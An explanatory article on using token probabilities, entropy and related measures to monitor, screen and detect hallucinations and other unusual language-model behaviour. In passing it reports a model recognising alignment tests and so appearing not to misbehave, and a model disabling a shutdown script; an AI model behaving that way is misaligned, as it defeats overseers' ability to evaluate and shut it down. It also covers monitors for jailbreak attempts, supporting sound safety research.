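# Inspecting Token Probabilities to Detect Unusual Language Model Behaviour

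## Token probabilities, entropy and alternative continuations

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Users normally see only the generated text, but researchers can also examine the probability the model gave each token in it, the probabilities it gave the alternatives, and how evenly it spread probability across all of them. Researchers use these numbers for screening, a first check that selects outputs or tokens for more intensive study. Screening takes little extra computation because the model already computes the probabilities to generate text.

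### From scores to text

Generation is a loop. The model reads the text so far and computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which the user or the service chooses; T = 1 leaves the model's own distribution unchanged. A sampler then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the loop starts again. *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which might complete "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is" with "about 1,000 metres". The sentence is grammatical, but the height is wrong, and no step in the loop looks up the correct one.

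Suppose only four tokens could come next, A, B, C and D, with logits 2.40, 1.79, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are about 11, 6, 2 and 1, which sum to 20, so the probabilities are about 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, but four are enough to work through every measure below.

### The measures

The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability. Certainty gives zero and everything else gives a negative number: −0.60 for A, −2.30 for C. Surprisal is the same quantity with the sign turned round:

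$$s(t) = -\ln p(t)$$

Token C therefore has a surprisal of 2.30 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Some tools use base-2 logarithms and report bits; one nat is 1.44 bits. Logarithms are convenient because they turn products into sums. A passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it, so its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. In its guide to log-probabilities, OpenAI recommends perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal, as a gauge of overall confidence.

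Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability at one position. It is the average surprisal that a draw from the distribution would have:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

For the four candidates, the terms are 0.33, 0.36, 0.23 and 0.15, which sum to an entropy of 1.07 nats, or 1.54 bits. The entropy would be zero if one token were certain and 1.39 nats if all four were equally likely. Entropy is the same whichever token the sampler draws, while surprisal depends on the token drawn. A surprisal of 2.30 nats is high where the entropy is 1.07 nats, but marks an unusually likely token where the entropy is 5 nats.

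The margin between the top two tokens is the difference between their log-probabilities:

$$m = \ln p_{(1)} - \ln p_{(2)}$$

In the example, the margin is ln(0.55/0.30) = 0.61, which is also the gap between the two logits. A margin near zero means the two most likely tokens had nearly equal probabilities.

The remaining two measures compare distributions. The log-ratio is the difference between the log-probabilities that two models, or two copies of one model, give the same token, and the KL divergence is its average, taken over the first distribution:

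$$r(t) = \ln p(t) - \ln q(t), \qquad D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\, r(t)$$

Let a reference model give the four tokens 0.60, 0.34, 0.01 and 0.05. The log-ratio of C is ln(0.10/0.01) = 2.30: the first model makes C ten times as likely as the reference does. The KL divergence is only 0.14 nats, because C carries a tenth of the weight and the small changes in A and B pull the other way. Exchange the two models and the divergence becomes 0.07, so the order matters. (The two copies may even share the same weights and differ only in the software that runs them, a training-inference mismatch that causes trouble in reinforcement learning.)

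Many services report only the few most likely tokens. If a service reported only A and B, we could still calculate the margin between them, but not the entropy. Discarding the other tokens and rescaling 0.55 and 0.30 to sum to one gives 0.65 nats, well below the true 1.07. The two reported probabilities are consistent with an entropy of 0.97 nats if the missing 0.15 belongs to one token, and with 2.01 nats if it is spread evenly over a thousand. The list would also omit C and D, although the sampler picks one of them 15% of the time, so we could not see from it that a failure beginning with C was possible.

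### Viewing an output, and following what it nearly was

Some viewers display token probabilities on the text itself. OpenAI's old completion playground was an early example, and Columbia University's *TokenProbe* shows each prediction with its distribution and alternatives. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) gives a fuller description of one such viewer, a browser tool for comparing two models' answers to the same prompt. Berry built it for close reading in the humanities, but its display also suits anyone looking for unusual tokens.

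LLMbench leaves a token uncoloured if its probability was above roughly 70%. Below that, the background shifts from pale yellow through orange to deep red as the probability falls. A curve above the text plots each token's entropy, and buttons jump to the positions with the highest entropy or to "forks", where the chosen token had a probability below 70%. Clicking a token lists the alternatives.

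Berry examines the 26th token of an answer from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about an essay by Italo Calvino. The token is "concerning", which follows "particularly" and had a probability of 11.76%. Three candidates ranked above it: "the" at 15.11%, "through" at 13.91% and "in" at 12.80%. "Themes" tied with it, and lower-ranked tokens shared about 34.7%. The 26th token of the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o was "and", with a probability of 49.27%. The most likely alternative was a full stop, at 37.19%.

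The tool reports an entropy of 2.315 bits for the Gemini position, which is too low. The five listed probabilities give exactly this figure when rescaled to sum to one, so the calculation leaves out the remaining 34.7% of the distribution. No unlisted token can be likelier than the fifth on the list, so that 34.7% must be spread over at least three tokens, and the true entropy must be at least about 3.0 bits. For GPT-4o, the five listed tokens hold 99.7% of the probability, so the reported 1.567 bits is nearly right. The tool therefore understates the difference in entropy between the two positions because the Gemini list is less complete.

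Berry also considers what the alternatives would have done to the sentence: "the", for instance, would have opened a different grammatical structure. That is a reader's guess, and an experiment can replace it. Cut the answer just before the token of interest, put the alternative in its place, give the model the prompt together with this beginning, and let it write on to the end. Then do this many times over, and as often again with the original token in place, since a single continuation shows only one of the ways in which the text could have gone. The results combine by simple arithmetic:

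$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_t p(t)\, P(\text{failure} \mid t)$$

If a candidate token C has probability 0.10 and 30 of 100 continuations sampled from C end in a failure, C contributes about 0.03 to the chance of failure at that position. The 30% estimate has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Without such sampling, a list of alternatives shows only the next token, and two candidates that seem to lead to different answers may lead to the same one two words later.

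### What counts as unusual

Low token probabilities are the obvious thing to look for, but they are also common in ordinary prose. In another run of the Calvino prompt, Berry found an average token probability of 73.2%, and the token with the highest entropy in the answer was "the". Many low probabilities reflect a choice among near-synonyms or sentence openings, because token entropy mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about meaning.

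A token's probability can also be unexpectedly high. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's chat model ten prompts that call for a random choice, with five samples for each version of a prompt. Both models answered "heads" on every coin flip. GPT-4.1 gave "heads" a probability of almost 1.0, or 0.999 when the prompt asked for a fair coin. For a die roll, it gave "4" a probability of 0.96, compared with 0.167 for a fair die, and the entropy was 0.28 bits instead of 2.58. "Heads" and "4" are both valid answers, so the problem is visible in the text only when the prompt is repeated, but it is visible in the probabilities after one response. A viewer that colours only unlikely tokens would not highlight these answers.

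Finally, a reading can look normal by itself but have shifted from a reference. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use such shifts to monitor models that companies serve over the internet. They request a single token of output, average each candidate's log-probability over repeated requests, and test statistically for a shift over time. The test detects changes as small as one step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), at a thousandth of the cost of existing methods. It can show that something in the served model changed, but identifying the cause requires other evidence. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) compares the log-probabilities of the first 20 tokens that a model produced in common across different environments. The tokens need to match because once two texts diverge, their later probabilities depend on different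 preceding text and are no longer directly comparable.

To turn any of these readings into a detector, one picks a score, such as the highest surprisal in a response, and flags responses that score above a threshold. The usual measure of a detector's quality is AUROC, the probability that a random failure scores higher than a random normal response, with ties counting half. Suppose two failures score 2.3 and 0.5 and two normal responses score 0.6 and 0.1. The failure scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC does not depend on how rare failures are. If one response in a thousand is a failure, and a detector catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 5% of normal responses, only about one in 57 flagged responses is a failure.

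The natural alternative to such a score is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text). A probe can use information that the output probabilities don't contain, but it needs labelled examples and access to the model's activations.

### How a reading goes wrong

Truncated lists also cause problems when there are more than two candidates. Toney-Wails and Wails received at most 20 alternatives from OpenAI and DeepSeek, so they added an artificial "other" token to hold the remaining probability. They note that the resulting entropy is still likely to be a slight underestimate. Adding up a list before interpreting it reveals any missing probability. In *How do logprobs work for chat completion API (for GPT-4.1)*, a user reports that the model almost always gave a text the score 8, yet the list showed "8" at about one in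 a hundred billion. The nine probabilities in the post total roughly 0.000000015. Almost all the probability was therefore on something outside the list, which either lacked its top entry or belonged to another position. The list also had separate entries for "8", " eight", " Eight" and " ocho", which have to be added together to get the probability of the number eight.

Temperature and filters cause a subtler error. A service may report probabilities before or after it applies them, and the results differ a good deal. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, is a common filter: it keeps the likeliest tokens until their total reaches a chosen share, then discards the rest. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number. For the four candidates:

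| | Model's own | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.07 | 0.67 | 1.29 | 0.65 |

At temperature 0.5, the surprisal of C rises from 2.30 to 3.70, although the model is the same. The filter makes C impossible. Many services don't disclose these settings, so Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023) developed ways to infer them from outside the system. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* describes these methods.

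The die rolls may include an example of this problem. DeepSeek's model rolled a 4 in all five samples of the plain prompt, yet Toney-Wails and Wails report a mean probability of 0.3 for its answer. If the sampler had used such probabilities, it would produce five fours in a row less than 1% of the time. This could be luck, or the reported probabilities may not be the ones the sampler used.

Numerical precision limits how small a difference between token probabilities can be measured. The log-probability of a token is its logit minus a constant that all tokens at the position share. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues search for a constant that, when added to all 20 reported values, gives numbers that a particular storage format can represent. If one exists for a coarse format, the logits almost certainly had that format, since 20 values are unlikely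 to fit it by chance. By this method, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use BF16, a 16-bit format, for their logits, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 use the 32-bit FP32. Between 16 and 32, BF16 can represent only steps of 0.125, so two logits in that range either tie exactly or differ by a factor of at least 1.13 in probability. A smaller gap in the underlying calculation is rounded to zero or up to a full step. Log-probabilities can also vary between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues found that those from commercial services are generally non-deterministic, so a single odd value should be checked with a repeat request before trying to explain it.

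When a word spans several tokens, averaging their probabilities can hide the model's uncertainty. Suppose a tokeniser splits a surname into three pieces with probabilities 0.20, 0.99 and 0.98. The last two are high only because the first piece has already determined the name. The whole name has a probability of 0.19, but the per-token average (the geometric mean) is 0.58. Even a single character, such as an emoji, can span several tokens, so OpenAI's interface returns the underlying bytes to let users reassemble it. Different models also split text differently. LLMbench has a button for positions where the two answers differ, and it finds 281 of them in the Calvino comparison. The shorter answer has only 287 tokens, so nearly every position qualifies, and the count is of little use for finding anything unusual.

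### Who can read them now

As of October 2026, most of the strongest commercial models do not return token probabilities. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* says to remove log-probability requests unless the model's reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, and GPT-6.1 Sol lack that setting. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it, so their token probabilities describe the model with its reasoning switched off. A model documented as supporting log probabilities may still not return a full list of alternatives. Users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. They usually got the value for the chosen token, but on most of the models, requesting two or more alternatives produced a server error.

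In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced log-probabilities on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that log-probabilities had stopped from one day to the next. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether their absence was a bug, and was told that it was intended and that 3.X models no longer return them. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but one user in the other thread had lost them there too.

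Anthropic's public interface does not provide log-probabilities, as Berry notes. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents how to call Claude models with OpenAI's software, lists both log-probability fields as "Ignored", so a program that requests them gets an ordinary answer with neither the numbers nor an error message. DeepSeek returned 20 alternatives per position in 2025. For xAI, the documentation of the programming library Pydantic includes settings that request log-probabilities and alternatives, but it does not establish whether the newest Grok models support them.

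One reason providers withhold token probabilities is to hinder distillation, the training of a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly accepts that probabilities would make distillation easier, but argues that providers should still return at least the top 20 because developers need them to judge how reliable an answer is. The article also describes a second restriction, which matters just as much for following alternatives. Most chat services do not let a developer write the beginning of the model's answer, and Anthropic, which used to allow it, stopped with its Claude 4.6 models. Without that option, developers cannot keep the text up to a chosen token and sample again from there. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have neither restriction. A researcher who runs one can read the whole distribution before any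 filtering and restart the text at any token.

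## Three views of what token probabilities can show

Researchers disagree about how to use token probabilities. Some build monitors that compute a score from the probabilities and use it to decide whether an output passes. Others use the probabilities only to choose which outputs and tokens to investigate by examining the model's internals. Sceptics think the probabilities leave out too much, and prefer to read activations, compare the meanings of several answers or read the model's written reasoning.

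### Probabilities as a monitor

The case for monitoring token probabilities starts with a reason to expect failures to change them. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) give such a reason for hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the source material. When a model's training data cover a subject well, the context leaves only a few plausible next tokens, so entropy is low. When the data cover it poorly, the context rules out fewer tokens, so the probability spreads out and entropy rises. On this account, the model's ordinary training already produces the signal, so there is no need to train a detector or to generate the answer several times, as methods that compare samples require.

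Such a monitor still needs a standard of what is normal. Villani and colleagues pool the token entropies of earlier responses into a reference distribution and test whether a new response fits it. Ideally, someone first removes the hallucinations from the pool, but skipping this step does little harm if hallucinations are rare. In the simplest case, let F₀(h) be the share of tokens in good responses with an entropy of at most h, F₁(h) the same share for hallucinations, and γ the fraction of pooled tokens that come from hallucinations. The pooled curve then differs from the clean one by

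$$|F_\gamma(h) - F_0(h)| = \gamma\,|F_1(h) - F_0(h)| \le \gamma$$

With γ = 0.02, the unlabelled reference is off by at most two percentage points at any entropy, so a company could build it from ordinary traffic. The bound is based on token counts, though, so a few long failures distort the reference more than the same number of short ones. Someone also has to check flagged responses by hand to learn how many are failures.

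Token probabilities also retain some information about how an output developed. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, point out that two attacks on a model's safety training can produce equally harmful answers even though signs of refusal appeared briefly in one case and never in the other. Judging only the final text misses this difference, though the two attacks may call for different defences. Their method, Temporal Logit Observability, separates such cases by tracking the balance between refusal and compliance words from token to token. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, similarly argue that averaging hides when a model was uncertain during a hallucinated response. A response with slight uncertainty throughout can have the same average surprisal as one in which the model was uncertain only about an invented date.

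Few detectors work without any training, labels or activations. Shapiro and colleagues train HALT, a small network, on labelled responses. Temporal Logit Observability needs no training, but Park and colleagues calibrate it using sets of harmful and benign prompts, and it requires scores for particular words that a top-20 list usually omits.

The argument from access is also weaker than it was. Shapiro and colleagues write that most modern interfaces return the top log-probabilities, but those for most of the strongest commercial models no longer do. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its activations as well as its token probabilities. The argument therefore applies only to services that return probabilities but hide activations. Elsewhere, the case for monitoring probabilities has to be that it is simple and needs little compute.

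### Probabilities as a screen

Screening requires less precision than monitoring. In the earlier example, only about one in 57 flagged responses was a real failure, so a monitor that blocked every flagged response would block about 56 good answers for every bad one. But a researcher looking for failures to study would read about 57 flagged responses to find one, compared with 1,000 responses chosen at random.

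The same reasoning applies within a response. A 1,000-token answer from a model with 50 layers involves 50,000 sets of activations, one for each layer at each token, which is too many to study in full. Token probabilities can help researchers choose where to begin. When two tokens were nearly equally likely, researchers can also examine the activations to investigate why the model produced one rather than the other.

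Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to explain models' behaviour by their internal computations, has come closest to stating this approach in general terms. In December 2025 the team announced that it had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now advises researchers to choose an objective task that tracks what they care about, try the simplest methods on it first, and develop complicated ones only when those fail.

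The main example in Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed never to misbehave in Anthropic's alignment tests, because it had recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between prompts about being in a test and prompts about talking to a real user. They subtracted that difference from the model's activations and could then resume testing. They did not need a detailed map of the model to do this.

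The team's examples of simple methods are prompting, steering (changing activations directly, as Anthropic did), probing and reading the chain of thought, which is the model's written reasoning. The examples don't include token probabilities, so extending the advice to them is an inference that the team doesn't make. The inference is reasonable, because reading a probability takes less work than training a probe. But the advice can also be a reason not to use token probabilities, since reading the chain of thought is easy too and is sometimes enough. For example, screening token probabilities would have added nothing when Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. They told it that shutdown took precedence over everything else, and it always complied.

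Nanda also reports that sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many candidate features, help researchers who don't yet know what they are looking for, but that simple probes do better when researchers know which concept they want to detect. When a token is flagged, researchers usually don't know what is odd about it, or whether anything is. They may therefore need fairly elaborate tools to follow up a screen that takes little compute.

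One critic of this advice replied that open-ended curiosity drives important scientific work, and that nobody can predict how a breakthrough will pay off. The team conceded that this may be true, and its members disagree about how much weight it deserves, but they think researchers already favour curiosity-driven work too heavily. The first dangerous systems may also differ from today's language models, so lessons from current tasks may not transfer. And a simple method can pass its test for the wrong reason. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions.

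The objection about curiosity applies directly to a screen, because the screen determines which failures researchers study. If it never flags confident errors, researchers could examine flagged tokens for years and still leave those errors out of their account of how models fail. They can address this by also inspecting a random sample of unflagged outputs, but that reduces the amount of work the screen saves.

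### The case for reading something else

The sceptics' main evidence is confident errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) argues that models can hallucinate with high certainty even when they know the correct answer. *HACK* (2025) sorts hallucinations by certainty and by knowledge, and looks for cases in which a model consistently answers a direct prompt correctly but fails on a prompt with the same meaning. Villani and colleagues' account has difficulty explaining such cases, because the model can produce the right answer, which rules out thin training data as the cause, yet it concentrates probability on the wrong one. Errors may be even harder to detect when a model has learned a falsehood, since its output distribution may not distinguish the falsehood from a fact.

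Sceptics also object that token probabilities "conflate semantic uncertainty", as *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) puts it, with uncertainty about how to phrase an answer. As a remedy, *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) proposed semantic entropy, which adds up the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing and measures how the total probability is spread across meanings.

The problem can arise at a single token. A model split evenly between "big" and "small" has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and so does a model split evenly between "big" and "huge", although only the first split leaves the size uncertain. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and Frasca, 2026), the source of these word pairs, gives the detector the identity of each candidate token along with its probability. So this part of the complaint applies to detectors that discard the words,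 and using the token identities from the same output can fix it. The identities won't help where two answers begin with the same words and differ only later.

Timing also affects what token probabilities can show. Once a model has produced the first piece of a wrong surname, it can assign high probability to the remaining pieces. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, find the same problem in responses that fall into a loop, where the model's confidence rises only after the text has begun to repeat. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) describes a "commitment point", the position in a chain of reasoning at which uncertainty is most informative about failure. After that point, the model is committed to a line of reasoning and further uncertainty is noise. This is a reason not to average over a whole response. It is less clearly a reason to reject token probabilities,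 because it also implies that they are informative at the right position.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) arranges token probabilities and their alternatives by where they occur in the model's computation. Each component of the network adds an update to a running internal state, the model turns that state into token probabilities, and the tokens form answers that have meanings. Each step can discard information. For example, two different internal states can produce the same token probabilities, and no analysis of those probabilities can then tell the states apart.

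Two questions put to a very small model show why no single way of measuring uncertainty suits every question. On a mathematical question, the sampled answers agree on a wrong result, so comparing their meanings detects no uncertainty, but the model's internal state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty. On a question of opinion, the token probabilities spread over many phrasings of a single stance, and comparing meanings works better. One small model can't show how common either case is.

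Methods that use more information can be harder to use. Liang and colleagues note that probing requires extra supervision and training, and that comparing meanings requires repeated sampling. In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues call reading the chain of thought one of the best safety techniques available, but present tasks on which it falls short. On data unlike the training examples, probes and a classifier that only weighs word frequencies often outperform GPT-5.2 reading the text. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5.2, which received at most a handful of labelled examples, while the classifiers were trained on data for each task.

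None of the methods Ivanova and colleagues compare uses token probabilities, so their results don't show whether using them would have helped. But they do use token probabilities to produce the correct answers for one task, estimating how confident a model is partway through its reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, add "So, the answer is:", and read the probabilities of the possible answers. Much of the sceptics' second complaint doesn't apply here, because the added phrase removes most of the model's freedom in wording.

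### Positions that fit together

Monitoring and screening can use the same score and differ only in how heavily they rely on it. A sceptic can also accept screening, because a flagged token may be worth checking even if the absence of a flag proves nothing. The main disagreement is between sceptics and anyone who would use a token-probability monitor as the only safeguard.

Several researchers combine the readings. *HaluNet* (2025) treats log-probability, entropy and internal states as "related but not interchangeable" views of one answer, and trains a detector on all three. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) suggest that token confidence could in principle catch an answer that is consistently wrong. Comparing the meanings of sampled answers misses this error because every sample agrees.

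That benefit is narrower than it sounds. If an answer had a total probability of 0.3 across all its wordings, ten samples would all give it only about once in 170,000 attempts. An answer that recurs this consistently must therefore have a high total probability. Any low token probabilities must come from the phrasing or the steps before the answer, and they help only if they tend to accompany wrong answers.

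### Where they part

Token probabilities can serve as a monitor only if most failures are detectable from them, but they can serve as a screen even if many are not. Whether a failure is detectable probably depends on its kind. A model is likely to spread its probability over several answers when it guesses at an obscure date, but not when it repeats a common misconception. A single AUROC over both kinds of failure would mostly reflect the proportion of each in the test set.

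How early the signal must appear depends on its use. For an auditor reviewing finished transcripts, a signal that appears halfway through the failure is as useful as an earlier one. Someone who wants to stop the model before it writes anything harmful needs the signal sooner, so even a detector that classifies finished responses perfectly may be useless for that purpose.

A flag also does not show that the token caused the failure. The answer may have gone wrong at that token, or the model may have been uncertain there because an earlier mistake left it with no good way to continue. Park and colleagues say their method is observational and identifies neither circuits nor causes. A researcher can test whether the token caused the failure by replacing it and sampling new continuations. A monitor works just as well if the token is only a symptom, but a researcher who examines the model's internals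 at that token may end up explaining the wrong computation.

Finally, a screen has to save more work than it creates. Pishehvar and colleagues work this out for a system that passes difficult questions from a small model to a large one. Suppose the system draws k answers from the small model for every question and then passes on a share r of the questions. If the large model costs c times as much per answer, the arrangement is cheaper than always using the large model only when

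$$k + rc < c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad c > \frac{k}{1-r}$$

With ten samples and a tenth of the questions passed on, the large model must cost more than 11 times as much as the small one. A screen that uses the token probabilities of a single answer needs only one sample (k = 1), which lowers the threshold to 1.1 times.

A screen that needs little compute is not necessarily useful, however. On a synthetic arithmetic test, Pishehvar and colleagues found that token confidence did worse than guessing, while a rule that used only the number of digits and operations in the question, and required no model, did as well as comparing meanings. In interpretability work, the main constraint is the researcher's time. A screen saves time only if the tokens it flags lead to an explanation sooner than tokens the researcher picks at random or by reading the answer.

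## Do hallucinations show up as uncertainty?

Most of the detectors described so far target hallucinations, and they rely on false claims having lower probabilities or higher entropies than true ones. The loss that a model minimises in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict existing text, shows why gaps in the training data should have this effect. Suppose that in texts like the one the model is reading, token i comes next with frequency q_i. If the model gives that token probability p_i, its average loss is

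$$L = -\sum_i q_i \ln p_i = H(q) + D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Training cannot change H(q), the entropy of the training text, so the loss is lowest only when the model's distribution p equals the text's distribution q. If 60% of the texts that give a minor composer's birth year say 1871 and the rest say 1872, the loss is lowest when the model assigns the two years probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. If the training data never mention her birth, the expected loss is lowest when the model spreads its probability over the years in which similar composers were born, and the sampled year is probably wrong.

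A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy: of the answers it gives with a probability of 0.7, 70% are correct. To measure departures from this, researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

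Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 70 are right, and 100 with a confidence of 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE, which is the average gap across all 200 answers, is 0.10.

Good calibration does not guarantee good detection. If a model gave every answer a confidence of 0.7 and was right 70% of the time, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would have an AUROC of 0.5 because it never varies. Inflating every confidence score without changing the order of the scores worsens calibration but leaves the AUROC unchanged. Poor calibration harms a detector's ranking only when the model is at least as confident in its errors as in its correct answers.

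The loss applies to tokens, so it's not obvious that whole answers should be calibrated too. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) derives the condition that the model must be able to predict, from the question alone, how its answers will divide among different meanings. The theory covers pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers with the same loss. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, but doesn't rule it out.

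### What later training does to confidence

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, and the reward has a different optimum from the pretraining loss. Suppose 1871 is the right year with a chance of 0.6, 1872 with a chance of 0.4, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. If the model answers 1871 with probability p, and 1872 otherwise, its expected reward is

$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

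This is highest at p = 1. The best policy is therefore to say 1871 every time, which gives an entropy of zero even though the answer is wrong 40% of the time. Training usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model, so it stops short of this extreme. Saying "I don't know" gets no reward under this scheme. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) criticises most benchmarks for similarly scoring "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which makes a blind guess always the better choice.

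The predicted concentration does occur. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) tracked a small model, Pythia 2.8B, during reinforcement learning from a reward model and found that the entropy of its first response token fell steadily. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes this to "preference collapse", in which, as training favours the answers people prefer, the model stops giving weight to alternatives that may be correct.

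*The Alignment Paradox* (2026), the newest direct comparison, tested models on 22,267 factual queries before and after post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Before post-training, each model made 38 to 104 high-confidence errors, at most 0.5% of the queries. Post-training raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of Mistral-Nemo-12B from 0.017 to 0.264 and that of LLaMA-3.1-8B from 0.018 to 0.262. It also moved errors above 0.95 confidence, where a monitor that flags only answers below 0.95 would miss them.

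The damage depends on the method and can be undone. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models, whose training had ended with reinforcement learning, on correct answers the models had generated themselves. This lowered the average ECE to 0.034, with an AUROC of 0.879. Additional reinforcement learning lowered the ECE slightly, to 0.135, but only because accuracy rose towards an already high confidence.

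Even before reinforcement learning, good calibration on factual queries does not extend to all tasks. On problems from the AMC mathematics competitions, every model that *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) examined had an ECE above 0.3, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers made the overconfidence worse. These problems may not meet the condition for calibration, because a model can hardly predict its own answer to a hard problem before working through it.

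Sometimes confidence even ranks incorrect answers above correct ones. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning, correct and incorrect reasoning attempts started with nearly the same confidence and then separated, so confidence could help select among finished answers. After on-policy distillation, which trains a model on its own outputs using a teacher's probabilities, incorrect attempts could have higher confidence than correct ones, and choosing the most confident answer then reduced accuracy.

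### Scores from a single response

The simplest detector averages the log-probabilities of a response's tokens. An average can hide a single doubtful date, so another option is to use only the lowest log-probability. This causes false alarms in long responses. If each token in normal text independently has a 2% chance of falling below the threshold, a normal 20-token response has a 33% chance of containing at least one such token, and a normal 200-token response has a 98% chance. Entropy can also be averaged across the response or measured by its highest value.

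Villani and colleagues combine the average and the extreme in their Calibrated Entropy Score (CES). They calculate the mean entropy and the maximum entropy of a response, look up what share of tokens in the reference distribution have an entropy at or below each, and take the geometric mean of the two shares:

$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{F_0(\bar h)\,F_0(h_{\max})}$$

Two ten-token responses can have the same mean entropy, 0.4, but different scores. Suppose the first has an entropy of 0.4 at every token, and the second has 0.2 at nine tokens and 2.2 at one. If 70% of reference tokens have an entropy of at most 0.4 and 98% have at most 2.2, the first response scores 0.70 and the second 0.83. A single high-entropy token raises the score less in longer responses, because the expected value of the second factor for m independent normal tokens is m/(m + 1), which is 0.91 for ten tokens and 0.995 for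 200. For long responses, the factor is therefore close to one whether or not they contain a hallucination, and the score depends almost entirely on the mean.

Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight question-answering datasets, with 500 responses for each of the 80 combinations. They used GPT-4.1-nano to judge which responses were hallucinations. Token entropies differed significantly between hallucinated and faithful responses in 72 combinations. When the researchers removed the difference in means, the remaining difference in shape was significant in all 80. But the differences were small, with a median difference in means of 0.19 standard deviations. If the entropies were normally distributed, a difference of that size would give an AUROC of about 0.55 for a single token and about 0.67 for the average of ten independent tokens. A detector based on token entropies therefore needs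 many tokens, and Villani and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is weak on responses of fewer than ten.

They report full results for two representative models. CES had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.79 for Llama-3-8B and between 0.62 and 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. It beat perplexity in ten of these 16 comparisons, but the average gain was about 0.005, well within the margin of error. Perplexity ranks responses exactly as the average log-probability does. They also compared 44 ways of summarising the entropies and found that theirs ranked best, so some of the gain may come from that selection. The entropy distribution does have a different shape when a model hallucinates, but a plain average of log-probabilities detects hallucinations almost as well as CES.

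Another detector uses something that probabilities omit. Adding 10 to every logit at a position leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so they contain no record of the logits' overall size. Minut, Dewidar and Masi proposed in 2026 that this size helps to identify hallucinations. Their "spilled energy" compares the logit of a suspicious token x with the logits of all candidates y at the next position:

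$$E = z(x) - \ln \sum_y e^{z(y)}$$

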